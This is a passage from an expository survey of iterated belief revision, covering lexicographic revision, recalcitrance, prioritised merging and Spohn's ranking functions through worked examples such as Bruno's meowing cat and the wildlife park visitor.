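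The drawback is that logically equivalent inputs can have different effects later on. The set {"Alice was there", "Alice or Bob was there"} contains no more information than "Alice was there". But if you revise by the set and then learn that Alice was not there, you keep its other member and conclude that Bob was. Delgrande and Jin accept this result and read the set as expressing a preference for believing that Alice was there or, failing that, that Bob was.

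Chandler and Booth agree that a set and a conjunction can call for different responses, but they find at least one of Delgrande and Jin's conditions uncompelling and think the plausible ones still lack a convincing construction. They propose building the new order by combining several orders with a family of methods they call TeamQueue aggregation. They also state a version of (C2) for sets that restricts only the worlds where *every* member is false. In the party example, the only such world is ¬a¬b, so this version doesn't prevent keeping Bob.

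Sets don't solve Bruno's original problem, because the meowing was a single piece of information and a set with one member works like an ordinary input. They also require you to decide, before you revise, whether giving up one fact means giving up the other, because the rule doesn't work this out from your plausibility order. For example, Delgrande and Jin agree that you might reasonably give up your belief about Bob if he and Alice are a couple who go everywhere together. But their condition requires you to keep it whatever order you started from, so you would have to take in the news as a conjunction instead.

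## Giving some information priority

Revising by a set of statements requires a person to decide in advance which pieces of information to accept or reject together. Another approach is to keep a ranked record of what one has been told, wait until items conflict, and then let the higher-ranked one prevail. The simplest ranking is by time.

### Newer information outranks older

*Lexicographic revision* gives each input priority over everything that came before it. Revising by A moves every A-world above every world where A is false and keeps the old order inside each group. Booth and Meyer credit the rule to Abhaya Nayak, who introduced it in 1993, and trace the idea to the same work by Spohn where they find natural revision.

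When Bruno hears the meowing, his order is [xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]. The two y-worlds move above the other two, and inside each pair the world with the cat outside stays on top:

[xy | ¬xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y]

This breaks two ties and reverses the comparison between x¬y and ¬xy. Each broken tie removes one pair of the form v ≤ w from the order, and the reversal removes one and adds another. That makes four changed pairs, the most that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow here, whereas natural revision changes one. Every world with meowing is now above every world without it, so Bruno strongly believes that there was meowing. The definition guarantees the same for any input that could be true. After the telephone call his order is

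[¬xy | ¬x¬y | xy | x¬y]

and he believes that the cat is not outside and that there was meowing.

The rule also gives the right result in two variants of the story where restrained revision fails. In one, Bruno expected to hear meowing only if his own cat was outside, so he started from [xy, x¬y | ¬x¬y | ¬xy]. The sound still puts both y-worlds on top, and he continues to believe after the call that there was meowing. In the other, he discovers before the call that the sound was only a squeaking door. Revising by ¬y gives [x¬y | ¬x¬y | xy | ¬xy], and the call then gives [¬x¬y | ¬xy | x¬y | xy], so he believes that there was no meowing.

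The name refers to dictionary order. If Bruno starts from total ignorance, one can read his final order off a list of his inputs, newest first, by writing 1 where a world makes the input true and 0 where it doesn't:

| World | ¬x (third input) | y (second input) | x (first input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬xy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬x¬y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x¬y | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The newest input on which two worlds differ determines their order, just as the first letter on which two words differ determines their alphabetical order. The ranked record therefore contains all the information in the order. *A Sequential Reversible Belief Revision Method Based on Polynomials* represents the order with lexicographically ordered polynomials, which makes the rule easy to implement and keeps track of the sequence of observations.

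Lexicographic revision also answers Rott's complaint that natural revision treats recency incoherently. Natural revision accepts the newest input over earlier beliefs that conflict with it, but then holds that input only weakly. Booth and Meyer describe the difference between the two methods as "most recent is best", which the success postulate already implies, versus "more recent is better", which applies to the whole sequence of inputs.

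### Recalcitrance

The condition that distinguishes lexicographic revision from the other rules is *recalcitrance*, which Nayak and colleagues introduced in 1996:

(Rec) If A is logically consistent with B, then A ∈ K ∗ A ∗ B.

Under this condition, a person who learns A and then B still believes A, provided that A and B are consistent. Independence is weaker, because whether it requires the person to keep believing A also depends on their earlier order.

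Recalcitrance forces every A-world above every world where A is false. Take an A-world v and a world w where A is false, and let B be true in just those two. B is consistent with A, so someone who learns A and then B must still believe A, which requires v to be strictly more plausible than w. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates (C1) and (C2) keep the old order inside the two groups. Together with AGM, the three conditions therefore leave lexicographic revision as the only possible rule. After two inputs, its results are

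K ∗ A ∗ B = K ∗ (A ∧ B) if A and B are consistent with each other
K ∗ A ∗ B = K ∗ B otherwise.

This gives the answers people wanted in two cases that were a problem for restrained revision. The teacher who hears from each boy that either he or a girl won now concludes that a girl did. With two boys, her order goes from [boy 1, boy 2 | girl] to [boy 1 | girl | boy 2] and then to [girl | boy 2 | boy 1]. The detectives who receive evidence against John and then against Mary conclude that both were involved, as Darwiche and Pearl thought they should, because the two pieces of evidence don't contradict each other.

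Recalcitrance doesn't protect your belief about Bob in the party example, because "Alice and Bob were both there" contradicts "Alice was not there". You still lose that belief.

Booth and Meyer object that recalcitrance makes whether an input is still believed after the next one depend entirely on the logical relation between the two, so the person's earlier beliefs have no influence. Bruno's story shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that after the call he learns that the cat was outside if and only if there was meowing. His last order was [¬xy | ¬x¬y | xy | x¬y], and the most plausible world that fits this is ¬x¬y. He concludes that he heard nothing, because the call came after the sound. If the call had come first, he would have concluded that the cat was outside. The quality of the telephone line and the clarity of the sound make no difference.

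### The red creature that is not a bird

The visitor to the wildlife park faces the same problem. Write r for "it is red" and b for "it is a bird". Under lexicographic revision, her order changes like this as she hears the local man's remark and then sees the creature up close:

- At the start: [rb, r¬b | ¬rb, ¬r¬b]
- "If it is red, it is a bird": [rb | ¬rb, ¬r¬b | r¬b]
- "It is not a bird": [¬r¬b | r¬b | rb | ¬rb]

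She now believes that the creature isn't red, although she saw its colour clearly. Recalcitrance makes this unavoidable, because "if it is red, it is a bird" is consistent with "it is not a bird", so she must keep both, and together they imply that it isn't red. Natural revision does better in this case. After the man's remark, it ranks r¬b second, and after the last observation it ranks r¬b first, so she keeps her belief about the colour and drops what he told her.

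Booth and Meyer take the other version, with the expert and the uncertain colour, as support for lexicographic revision, because there she should give up "red". The inputs arrive in the same order in both versions, so the difference comes from how much she should trust each item.

Giving priority to *older* information, as the tie-breaking step of restrained revision does, doesn't solve the problem either. Papini studied this step as a separate rule in *Iterated Revision Operations Stemming from the History of an Agent's Observations* (2001). If Bruno followed it alone, the telephone call would change nothing and he would keep searching the street, because his order already ranks both worlds with the cat outside above the other two. The visitor would start from [rb, r¬b | ¬rb, ¬r¬b], move to [rb | r¬b | ¬rb, ¬r¬b] after the man's remark, and still believe the creature is a red bird while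 looking at something that plainly isn't a bird.

The visitor should trust both of her own observations more than the casual informant's remark. She made one before the remark and the other after it, so neither "newest first" nor "oldest first" ranks the remark last. Restrained revision gets this version right because it accepts the newest input and otherwise favours the old order. But it wrongly gives the same answer when the informant is an expert.

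### Ranking by reliability

If the order of arrival is a poor guide to trust, one can rank the items directly. Gerhard Brewka and Bernhard Nebel both developed this idea for sets of sentences instead of worlds. Brewka's *Preferred Subtheories* (1989) covers default reasoning, which draws conclusions from rules that hold only normally. A formula follows if one can build a consistent argument for it from the most reliable hypotheses. Nebel's *Base Revision Operations and Schemes* (1994) applies a priority ordering to revision because some assumptions of the standard theory are unrealistic for a computer. The ordering covers only the sentences in a *base*, a limited set that represents what a person believes, rather than every sentence she accepts.

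Ranking pieces of information can take much less work than ranking worlds. With ten basic statements there are 1,024 worlds to rank, but someone who has received twenty pieces of information needs to rank only those twenty. *Twenty-Five Years of Preferred Subtheories* lists reasoning by analogy, judgment aggregation and voting among the areas where the idea has since been used.

When no two items have the same rank, there is a simple procedure for turning a ranked base into beliefs. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, call it *linear merging*:

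1. Start with no beliefs.
2. Take the most reliable item not yet considered.
3. If it is consistent with everything accepted so far, accept it. If not, skip it.
4. Repeat until no items are left, and believe whatever follows from the accepted ones.

The visitor's base contains r, "if r then b" and ¬b. With the casual informant, a sensible ranking puts ¬b first, r second and the remark "if r then b" last. The visitor accepts ¬b and then r, which is consistent with it. Together with r, the remark would imply that the creature is a bird, so she skips it and believes that the creature is red and not a bird.

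In the story with the expert, the ranking is ¬b, then "if r then b", then r. She accepts ¬b and then the expert's remark, which is consistent with it. Together they imply that the creature isn't red, so she skips r. She reaches the other answer from the same three items because their ranking differs between the two stories.

Any two of the three items are consistent, but all three together are not, so the procedure always accepts the two highest-ranked items and drops the third. The six possible rankings therefore produce only three outcomes, and the visitor only needs to decide which item she trusts least.

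Lexicographic revision is a special case of linear merging. If a person starts from total ignorance and ranks her inputs by time, newest first, the two give the same beliefs. Lexicographic revision forms its top level by starting with the worlds that satisfy the newest input, keeping only those that also satisfy the input before it, if there are any, and so on back to the oldest input.

### Items of equal rank

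When a person trusts two conflicting items equally, she needs some way of choosing among the consistent selections she could make. Suppose the detectives rank the new evidence against Mary first, and rank the evidence against John equally with their belief in a single culprit. They can keep one of the two lower items but not both. If they believe only what follows from both choices, they conclude that Mary did it and leave open whether John did too. Neither restrained nor lexicographic revision could give them this suspended judgement.

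The detectives' method considers every consistent selection of items that would become contradictory if any other item were added. An alternative keeps the largest possible number of items at each rank. *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*, by Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues, compares versions of both that give priority to higher ranks.

The two methods differ when information accumulates. Suppose the visitor has one report that the creature is red, and then n different people each tell her both that it is a bird if it is red and that it is not a bird. She trusts all these statements equally. To make her record consistent, she must drop the one report of red, all n copies of the conditional, or all n copies of "it is not a bird". The first option keeps 2n statements and the others keep n + 1. With n = 1 there is a three-way tie, but from n = 2 onwards she gives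 up "red" if she counts statements. Booth and Meyer thought this was the right answer for separate sources, but restrained revision never reaches it. If she does not count, all three options remain admissible however large n is, so she never forms an opinion about the colour.

Stalnaker's composers example shows that counting is not always better. Someone starts with three equally trusted items: Verdi is Italian, Bizet is French, and Satie is French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so she can keep only one of the items about them, but either way she keeps the one about Satie. She then learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots too. Now she can keep either the item about Verdi or the two about Bizet and Satie. Without counting, both choices are admissible and she has no opinion about Satie, which seemed the reasonable reaction. With counting, she keeps the pair and concludes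 that all three composers were French.

If she doesn't count, she gives up a belief about Satie that the second input did not contradict, which violates preservation. Benferhat and colleagues found a corresponding difference in default reasoning. Counting satisfies rational monotony, a condition closely related to preservation, while the other method fails even a weak version of it. So the choice between them depends partly on what one thinks of Stalnaker's objection to AGM.

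Benferhat and colleagues also wanted to avoid what they call the *drowning effect*. A cruder way to use a ranking is to accept whole levels from the top until one causes a contradiction, then discard that level and everything below it. Suppose Bruno trusts the telephone call most, then his belief that the cat went outside, and then his hearing. He accepts ¬x, finds that x contradicts it, and stops, so he loses the meowing although it played no part in the conflict. Natural revision gave him the same result, but because of when he heard the sound rather than where it ranked. Linear merging avoids the loss by skipping x and continuing to y.

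### Revision as merging

Delgrande and colleagues argue that iterated revision should be treated as a special case of merging ranked information. Applying the success postulate at every step gives newer inputs priority over older ones, so someone who is told ¬p and then p ends up believing p. This makes sense if the world is changing. But most work on revision assumes that the world stays the same while information about it arrives, in which case the order of arrival has no significance in itself.

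In their example, a person comes home to three messages on an answering machine, each from a different friend reporting on a party she missed. It would be strange to give the last message the most weight just because it came last. Historians sometimes have reason to prefer older reports, because the writers were closer to the event.

Delgrande and colleagues note, following Friedman and Halpern, that one can deal with change, such as the cat in Bruno's story moving about, by attaching times to statements. "The cat was outside at noon" and "the cat was in the office at half past twelve" are compatible, so a person can accept both without giving either priority. Only reports about the same moment conflict, and the order in which those arrive is again irrelevant.

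In their framework, each item is a consistent formula with a degree of reliability, and several items may share a degree. Earlier beliefs are recorded as items like any others. Reliability differs from likelihood. "Alice and Bob were there" can never be more likely than "Bob was there", but it can be more reliable if it comes from a better source.

They then state conditions on merging. Three of them do most of the work:

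- Less reliable items never overturn what the more reliable ones have settled.
- If all the items are consistent together, one accepts them all.
- One can work down the ranking a level at a time, merging each level with the result from the levels above it.

The first two conditions imply that if the most reliable levels are jointly consistent, one accepts everything in them. If newer inputs count as more reliable, one must therefore accept both of the last two inputs whenever they are consistent with each other. This property is called recalcitrance. Independence also follows, as do (C3) and (C4), while (C1) follows from the second and third conditions.

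This derivation weakens the wildlife case against recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is read as a condition on the two most *reliable* items, it gives the right result. When the informant is casual, those items are the visitor's two observations, and she should keep both. Recalcitrance seemed too strong because it required her to keep the casual remark, but the remark was placed second only because it arrived second.

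The postulate (C2) does not follow from the conditions. Delgrande and colleagues show that adding it makes linear merging the only possibility when each level has a single item. Under (C2), a more reliable item completely cancels a less reliable one that it contradicts. Delgrande and colleagues think this is questionable when the less reliable item has several parts, as it did with Alice and Bob.

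One alternative measures the distance between two worlds by counting the basic statements on which they differ. If the weaker report says that Alice and Bob were both there, it allows only the world in which that is true. When a more reliable report says that Alice was not there, you move to the nearest world without her, which still has Bob in it. You keep your belief about him without having to split the weaker report into a set of statements. However, the result depends on which statements you treat as basic, and you would still believe Bob was there even if you knew that he never goes anywhere without Alice, unless that were also in the record.

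Like Delgrande and Jin's sets, ranked bases are sensitive to how beliefs are written. When ¬a ranks higher, {a, b} leaves you with b, but {a ∧ b} does not. Whether this is a fault depends on what the sentences stand for. If each sentence is a separate report, the difference shows which reports came together, but if someone just happened to write her beliefs in one form, it is hard to see why her later opinions should depend on it.

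Delgrande and colleagues also distinguish merging evidence from two other tasks called revision. In one, the plausibility order represents general background knowledge and the inputs are facts about a particular case that are known for certain, so the order has no reason to change. Bruno would find the most plausible world in which there was meowing and the cat was not outside, and would believe both. Because his inputs must be certain, "the cat is outside" could not be one of them. It would be a conclusion he had drawn from seeing the cat disappear down the stairs.

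The other task is to revise the background knowledge itself, for instance after learning a new general rule. Here one might want to accept the rule and change as little else as possible, which Delgrande and colleagues suggest is the rationale behind natural revision. If they are right, the usual counterexamples apply natural revision to a task it was not suited for. But Boutilier's own motivating case was a technician who runs a series of tests on one faulty machine. Her test results, like the meowing, are evidence about a particular thing, so his defenders can't simply dismiss the counterexamples as misuse.

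### Where the ranking comes from

The obvious objection to prioritised merging is that someone has to supply the ranking. Natural revision needs only a plausibility order and an input, whereas prioritised merging also requires a judgement about every item. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, had already criticised the theories of AGM and Nebel for making strong assumptions about what information is available to guide a revision.

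The ranking can come from several places. Benferhat, Dubois and Prade, in *An overview of inconsistency-tolerant inferences in prioritized knowledge bases*, describe equally reliable sources whose information an expert has ranked by certainty. Combining their information into one ranked base works only if the scales are comparable, so that "fairly certain" means the same for each source. *Belief revision by examples* (2014) proposes working out how reliable sources are from the results of earlier merging. If the visitor has already settled one disagreement between the local man and the expert, she may be able to use the outcome to decide whom to trust next time. The first time she merges anything, though, the ranking must come from somewhere else.

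Liberatore (2016), in *Belief Merging by Source Reliability Assessment*, tries to rule out some reliability orderings using the information alone. One assumes an ordering, merges accordingly, and compares the result with what the sources provided. If the result rejects something from a source assumed to be completely reliable, the assumption was incoherent and one can exclude that ordering. Liberatore proves that this can happen. But the test would not help the visitor choose a strict ranking of her three items, because linear merging always accepts whichever item she puts first.

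Delgrande and colleagues have a good reply to the objection. A rule that satisfies success also ranks its inputs, with the newest first, and they see no reason to think that the newest input is the most reliable when the world is static. Booth and Meyer end with a similar worry about their own class of rules, asking why the latest input should be so prominent. They suggest studying a wider range of rules, with lexicographic revision at one end and Papini's at the other.

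The usual defence of success, that the person has already decided to accept the input, gives no reason to prefer the newest input when inputs conflict, because she accepted the earlier ones in the same way. The better, practical defence of recency is that inputs always arrive in some order, so a person who has no idea which source is better still gets an answer. But an arbitrary answer is not obviously better than suspending judgement, which equal ranks allow her to do.

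The burden is also lighter than the objection suggests, because only conflicting items need a ranking. Bruno's record contains x, y and ¬x. Since y is consistent with each of the others, linear merging accepts it under all six rankings. Bruno needs to decide whether he trusts the telephone call more than his earlier belief about the cat, but he does not need to compare the reliability of his hearing with either. No strict ranking of these three items would lose the meowing, so a lack of information about reliability does not explain why natural revision loses it.

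For the same reason, ranking alone can't help with the moving shape under the truck. If Bruno records "that is a cat", he keeps it under every ranking, although he took the shape for a cat only because he thought his own cat was there. He has to record something weaker, such as "if my cat is outside, that is a cat". After the call he accepts ¬x and keeps the weaker item, but he can no longer infer anything about the shape from it.

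He must also rank the weaker item below his belief that the cat is outside. Otherwise, if he looked under the truck and saw that the shape was a plastic bag, he would conclude that his cat had never left the station. Ranking by recency leads to this mistake. Liberatore's uncontingent revision instead changes only how the worlds where the condition holds compare with one another.

Another limit of strict priority is that, under any ranking, no number of less reliable items can override a more reliable one. If the visitor ranks the expert's word just above that of ordinary passers-by, even a hundred passers-by who independently contradict the expert can't override it. Delgrande and colleagues consider relaxing this, so that enough repetitions of a less reliable statement could outweigh a more reliable one. That would violate their first condition on merging, and it would require knowing how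 much more reliable one item is than another, which a ranking doesn't specify.

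## Measuring how firmly something is believed

Like a ranking of sources, a plausibility order doesn't show how far apart its items are, and the rules considered so far don't assign strengths to inputs. *Ranking theory*, which Wolfgang Spohn began to develop in the 1980s, gives each world a number for how strongly the person disbelieves it and each input a number for how firmly she accepts it.

### Why Spohn rejected both extremes

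Spohn arrived at these numbers in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988) after considering and rejecting two rules that do without them, now called lexicographic revision and natural revision.

One of his reasons was that a person should be able to take back a change and return to her earlier state. Suppose Bruno has one of these two orders:

[xy, x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]
[xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]

If he hears the meowing, natural revision leaves him with the lower order in both cases. Lexicographic revision also gives the same result in both, [xy | ¬xy | x¬y | ¬x¬y]. Either way, he can't recover his earlier order from the new one. Spohn traces the problem to the deletion of empty levels. When all the worlds on a level have moved away, the level disappears, along with the record of the gap.

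He also objected that both rules make too much depend on the order of inputs. He granted that the order may matter when two pieces of information conflict, but argued that information normally just accumulates, and then it should make no difference which piece came first. Under both rules, Bruno's ordering after learning x and y depends on which he learned first, even though x and y don't conflict.

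The third problem is how firmly the input is believed. Lexicographic revision puts even the least plausible world where the input is true above the most plausible world where it is false. Spohn thinks only the most certain information could justify this. Natural revision treats the input as "only minimally reliable". A person who revises this way gives up the input as soon as one consequence of it and her other beliefs turns out to be false, as Bruno does with the meowing.

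Spohn concluded that no degree of firmness is right for every input, so the description of each input must include its firmness. He also kept the empty levels, which makes the distances between worlds meaningful.

### Ranks

A *ranking function* κ assigns each world w a number κ(w), its degree of disbelief. At least one world must have rank 0. Spohn originally allowed infinite ordinals too, but whole numbers are enough here. The rank of a statement is the rank of the most plausible world where it is true:

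κ(A) = the smallest κ(w) among the A-worlds

A person believes A when κ(¬A) is greater than 0, and κ(¬A) then measures how firmly she believes it. She therefore believes whatever is true in all the worlds of rank 0, just as with a plausibility order she believed whatever was true in all the worlds on the top level.

Suppose she now comes to accept A with firmness α. Spohn's rule, *conditionalisation*, gives each world a new rank:

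κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A) if A is true in w
κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬A) + α if A is false in w

The A-worlds shift together until the best of them has rank 0, and the other worlds shift together until the best of them has rank α. Distances within each group stay the same.

The rule covers more than revision. Suppose a person already believes A with firmness 5. An α above 5 represents a further reason for A, and an α of 5 changes nothing. An α between 0 and 5 represents a reason against A that weakens her belief, though she still holds it, and an α of 0 leaves her with no opinion on A. Friedman and Halpern's scientist at the tower of Pisa can therefore respond sensibly to a single trial by continuing to believe that heavy things fall faster, but with firmness 4 instead of 5.

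The hundred passers-by can now outweigh the expert. If the expert's word has firmness 5 and each independent passer-by who contradicts it counts for 1, the person is undecided after hearing five of them and changes her mind after the sixth.

Changes are also reversible. If Bruno had no opinion about the meowing, accepted it with firmness 1 and then found out he had no reason to, he can conditionalise on y with firmness 0, which returns all the worlds to their old ranks, including the ones with the cat indoors.

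### The meowing again

Darwiche and Pearl used ranks for the one concrete revision operator in their 1997 work. As Jin and Thielscher explain, they needed an example to prove that their four postulates were consistent with AGM. When a person learns A, the operator changes the ranks as follows:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A) if A is true in w
κ′(w) = κ(w) + 1 if A is false in w

This is Spohn's rule with α set to κ(¬A) + 1. The person accepts new information with firmness 1, and if she already believed it, her belief becomes firmer by 1.

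Here are Bruno's ranks if he starts from total ignorance:

| World | Start | After x | After y | After ¬x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x¬y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ¬xy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬x¬y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After the telephone call, only ¬xy has rank 0, so he believes that the cat is not outside and that there was meowing. He keeps the second belief because hearing the sound made both worlds without meowing less plausible, including the one with the cat indoors. His order after he heard it was [xy | x¬y, ¬xy | ¬x¬y]. The Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow this order, but natural, restrained and lexicographic revision each produce a different one.

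If he had heard the meowing first and then come to believe that the cat was outside, his ranks would have been the same. Spohn proves a similar result for conditionalisation with stated firmnesses. The order of learning A and B makes no difference if "A and B", "A and not B" and "B and not A" all have rank 0 beforehand.

Repetition now has an effect, which it never has under natural revision. If Bruno hears the meowing a second time before the call, the ranks of xy, ¬xy, x¬y and ¬x¬y become 0, 1, 2 and 3. The firmness of his belief in the meowing rises from 1 to 2. The belief is also now strong, because both worlds with meowing are more plausible than both worlds without it.

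The Darwiche-Pearl operator strengthens a belief whenever an input repeats it, even if a source is only repeating itself. Under Spohn's rule, repeating an input with the same firmness has no effect, so a person who has gained new evidence must accept the input with a higher firmness. She therefore has to judge whether the repetition is new evidence, as she ought to.

The operator also makes it much too easy to overturn a belief that has built up over time. If Bruno has received ten reports that the cat is outside, he believes it with firmness 10. One contrary report then makes him believe the opposite with firmness 1, because the operator must satisfy the success postulate. Spohn's rule allows him to lower the firmness to 9 instead.

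### Disputed cases

When firmness is part of the input, some cases where the other rules gave different results depend on how two numbers compare. Suppose the visitor to the wildlife park accepts with firmness 3 that the creature is red, and accepts with firmness 1 the local man's casual remark that it is a bird if it is red. The red non-bird then has rank 1 and the non-red non-bird has rank 3, so when she sees that it isn't a bird, she still believes that it is red. If the colour was uncertain and the man was an expert, the firmnesses might be 1 and 3. The ranks would then be 3 and 1, and she would conclude that it isn't red. If she trusts both equally, she has no opinion about the colour.

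Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, use such numbers in a similar way, in a formalism whose if-then rules vary in firmness.

The detectives' case works the same way. They believe with firmness k that John and Mary were not both involved, and they have no opinion about which of them is guilty. They accept the evidence against John with firmness α, and then learn that Mary did it. The world where both are guilty now has rank k, and the world where only Mary is guilty has rank α. If α is greater than k, they conclude that both were involved. If α is smaller, they conclude that John was not involved, and if the two are equal, they suspend judgement about him.

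Darwiche and Pearl favoured the verdict that both were involved, but their operator never gives that verdict here, because it sets α to 1 and k is at least 1. The operator gives either suspended judgement or the verdict that Mary alone was involved.

Numbers don't help with Alice and Bob if the report of their attendance arrives as a conjunction, because the other three worlds stay tied. But Spohn also has a more general rule in which the input is itself a small ranking function. If you take in the report as rank 0 for both guests, 1 for either guest alone and 2 for neither, you keep your belief about Bob. As with Delgrande and Jin's sets of statements, you must decide in advance that the report contains two separate facts. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* adds that Spohn's conditionalisation conflicts with Parikh's relevance axiom, so ranks don't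 guarantee that an input about one subject leaves beliefs about other subjects unchanged.

### Independence

The argument against natural revision relied on the premise that the meowing was independent of where the cat was, and it was hard to say exactly what this meant. Ranks allow a definition. Two statements A and B are independent when their ranks add up,

κ(A ∧ B) = κ(A) + κ(B),

and the same holds if one negates either statement or both. Spohn proves that this is equivalent to a condition on learning: however a person changes the firmness of her belief in one statement, the rank of the other stays as it was.

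After Bruno came to believe the cat was outside, but before he heard anything, x and y were independent in this sense. Under the Darwiche-Pearl operator, they remain independent after he hears the meowing, because ¬x¬y then has rank 2, the sum of the ranks of ¬x and ¬y. The telephone call therefore leaves the firmness of his belief in the meowing at 1.

When Bruno hears the sound, natural revision gives him the order [xy | x¬y | ¬xy, ¬x¬y]. No choice of ranks for these levels makes x and y independent. Independence would require ¬x¬y to be less plausible than ¬xy by as much as x¬y is less plausible than xy, but the two indoor worlds are tied. So natural revision makes Bruno connect two subjects he had treated as unrelated, in response to a sound that gave him no reason to connect them.

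### The comparison with probability

Spohn modelled his rule on one that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed for probabilities. Ordinary conditioning makes a person certain of what she learns. Jeffrey's rule allows her to raise the probability of A to some value s below 1:

P′(w) = s · P(w) / P(A) if A is true in w
P′(w) = (1 − s) · P(w) / (1 − P(A)) if A is false in w

Here s has the role that α has in Spohn's rule. The probabilities within each group keep their proportions, whereas ranks keep their differences.

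Suppose Bruno is 90% confident that the cat is outside and thinks there is a 50% chance of meowing whether or not it is. The worlds xy and x¬y then have probability 0.45 each, and the other two have 0.05 each. He hears the meowing and raises the probability of y to 0.99, which gives ¬xy a probability of 0.099 and ¬x¬y only 0.001. After the telephone call, he raises the probability of ¬x to 0.99. The probability of y stays at 0.99, so Jeffrey's rule also preserves his confidence in what he heard.

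Spohn uses infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number, to explain the parallel between ranks and probabilities. If i is an infinitesimal, a statement has rank n when its probability is of the same order of magnitude as iⁿ. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding ranks, and adding probabilities corresponds to taking the smallest rank, because the largest probability determines the sum's order of magnitude.

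Ranks also give a simple account of plain belief. If a person believes everything with a probability above 0.99, she may believe of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose, without believing that they all will. With ranks, if ¬A and ¬B both have a rank above 0, so does "¬A or ¬B". A person who believes A and believes B therefore also believes "A and B".

Ordinary probabilities can also give this result. In *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*, Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues (2025) look for sets of worlds in which each world is more probable than all the worlds outside the set combined. A person believes whatever is true in every world of the smallest such set. With the probabilities above, Bruno at first believes only that the cat is outside. He then also believes that there was meowing, and after the call he believes that there was meowing and that the cat is not outside.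 They use Jeffrey's rule to change the probabilities and show that their approach satisfies suitably modified versions of the Darwiche-Pearl postulates.

Ranking theory also allows a higher standard for belief. In *Threshold-based belief change*, Raidl and Rott study people who believe a statement only when the rank of its negation exceeds some threshold, and find that preservation then fails. Suppose that Ann, Ben or Cal has taken your umbrella, with ranks 0, 1 and 2, and that your threshold is 1. You believe that it wasn't Cal. You then learn that it wasn't Ann. This is compatible with your belief, but it lowers the ranks of Ben and Cal to 0 and 1, so you no longer believe that it wasn't Cal. Anyone who shares Stalnaker's doubts about preservation may see this as an advantage.

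### What the numbers mean

Plausibility orders need only comparisons, and most people can say which of two things they would find more surprising. It is much harder to say whether one belief is three times as firm as another. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, admits that ranks "look arbitrary" and that one may wonder how two ranking functions with the same order differ.

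Spohn's reply follows the example of economics, where numerical utilities became respectable after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences satisfying certain axioms determine them. Spohn derives ranks from *contractions*, in which a person gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. In his theory, contracting by a belief A means conditionalising on A with firmness 0. No other number has to be specified for a contraction, whereas the result of several revisions depends on the firmness of each.

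Take two people who both have the order [xy | x¬y | ¬xy | ¬x¬y]. One assigns these worlds the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the other assigns them 0, 1, 2 and 4. Each gives up the belief that the cat is outside, and then the belief that there was meowing. The ranks change like this:

| World | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
| x¬y | 1 → 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 → 0 |
| ¬xy | 2 → 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 → 0 |
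| ¬x¬y | 3 → 1 → 0 | 4 → 2 → 1 |

The first person has no opinions left, but the second still believes that the cat is outside or there was meowing. The difference between 3 and 4 therefore affects plain beliefs, and one can detect it without asking anyone for a number.

Spohn uses sequences of contractions to compare differences between ranks in general. Under suitable assumptions, these comparisons determine the whole ranking function except for its unit, just as a length can be measured in metres or feet. Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, present the same result with a complete set of laws for repeated contraction.

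The assumptions are substantial. A person's contractions must obey the laws, one of which Spohn says is equivalent to the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, and she must have opinions about enough different statements. With only three worlds, no series of contractions can distinguish the ranks 0, 1 and 2 from 0, 1 and 5. Spohn's theorem requires at least six mutually exclusive statements at every finite rank that occurs, far more than Bruno's four worlds can provide.

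Bruno also can't learn from measurement how firmly to accept the meowing. In his 1988 work, Spohn treats this question as outside the theory. Experience directly changes a person's attitude to some statements, and the rule determines how the rest of her beliefs should adjust. He thinks the way the initial change comes about can't be assessed as rational or irrational. Jeffrey's rule likewise takes the new probability s as given.

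This leaves an important question unanswered, but Bruno often doesn't need a precise number. In the original story, any firmness above 0 is enough for him to still believe in the meowing after the call. The amount matters when he expected to hear meowing only if his own cat was outside, because the firmness then has to outweigh that expectation. The expectation gives xy and x¬y rank 0, ¬x¬y rank 1 and ¬xy rank 2. If he accepts the sound with firmness 1, he has no opinion about it after the call, and if he accepts it with firmness 2 or more, he still believes it.

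The same case shows a problem for the Darwiche-Pearl operator. On Spohn's account, doubling all of Bruno's ranks only changes the unit, but the operator still adds 1. With the original ranks, it leaves him undecided about the meowing after the call, and with the doubled ranks, it makes him believe there was none. Spohn's rule avoids this because the firmness of the input doubles along with everything else.

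## When the conservative answer is right

Restrained revision, lexicographic revision and the Darwiche-Pearl operator all let Bruno keep his belief in the meowing when he starts from total ignorance. In Liberatore's other story, about the moving shape under the truck, Bruno should lose his belief that the shape is a cat. Cats are unusual in this neighbourhood, and he takes the shape for a cat only because he thinks his own cat is out there. He no longer has that reason after the station employee phones, so he should have no opinion about what is under the truck.

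As before, x means "the cat is outside", but y now means "there is a cat under the truck". Starting from total ignorance, natural revision by x, y and then ¬x gives the order [¬xy, ¬x¬y | xy | x¬y], which correctly leaves Bruno with no opinion about whether there is a cat under the truck. The three rival rules leave him believing that there is one.

No rule can be right in both stories if they share a starting order and a sequence of inputs. Liberatore therefore faults the decision to apply natural revision to the meowing, not the rule itself. The argument assumes that both the starting orders and the inputs are the same, and Liberatore gives up the assumption about the inputs.

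### Accepting a conditional

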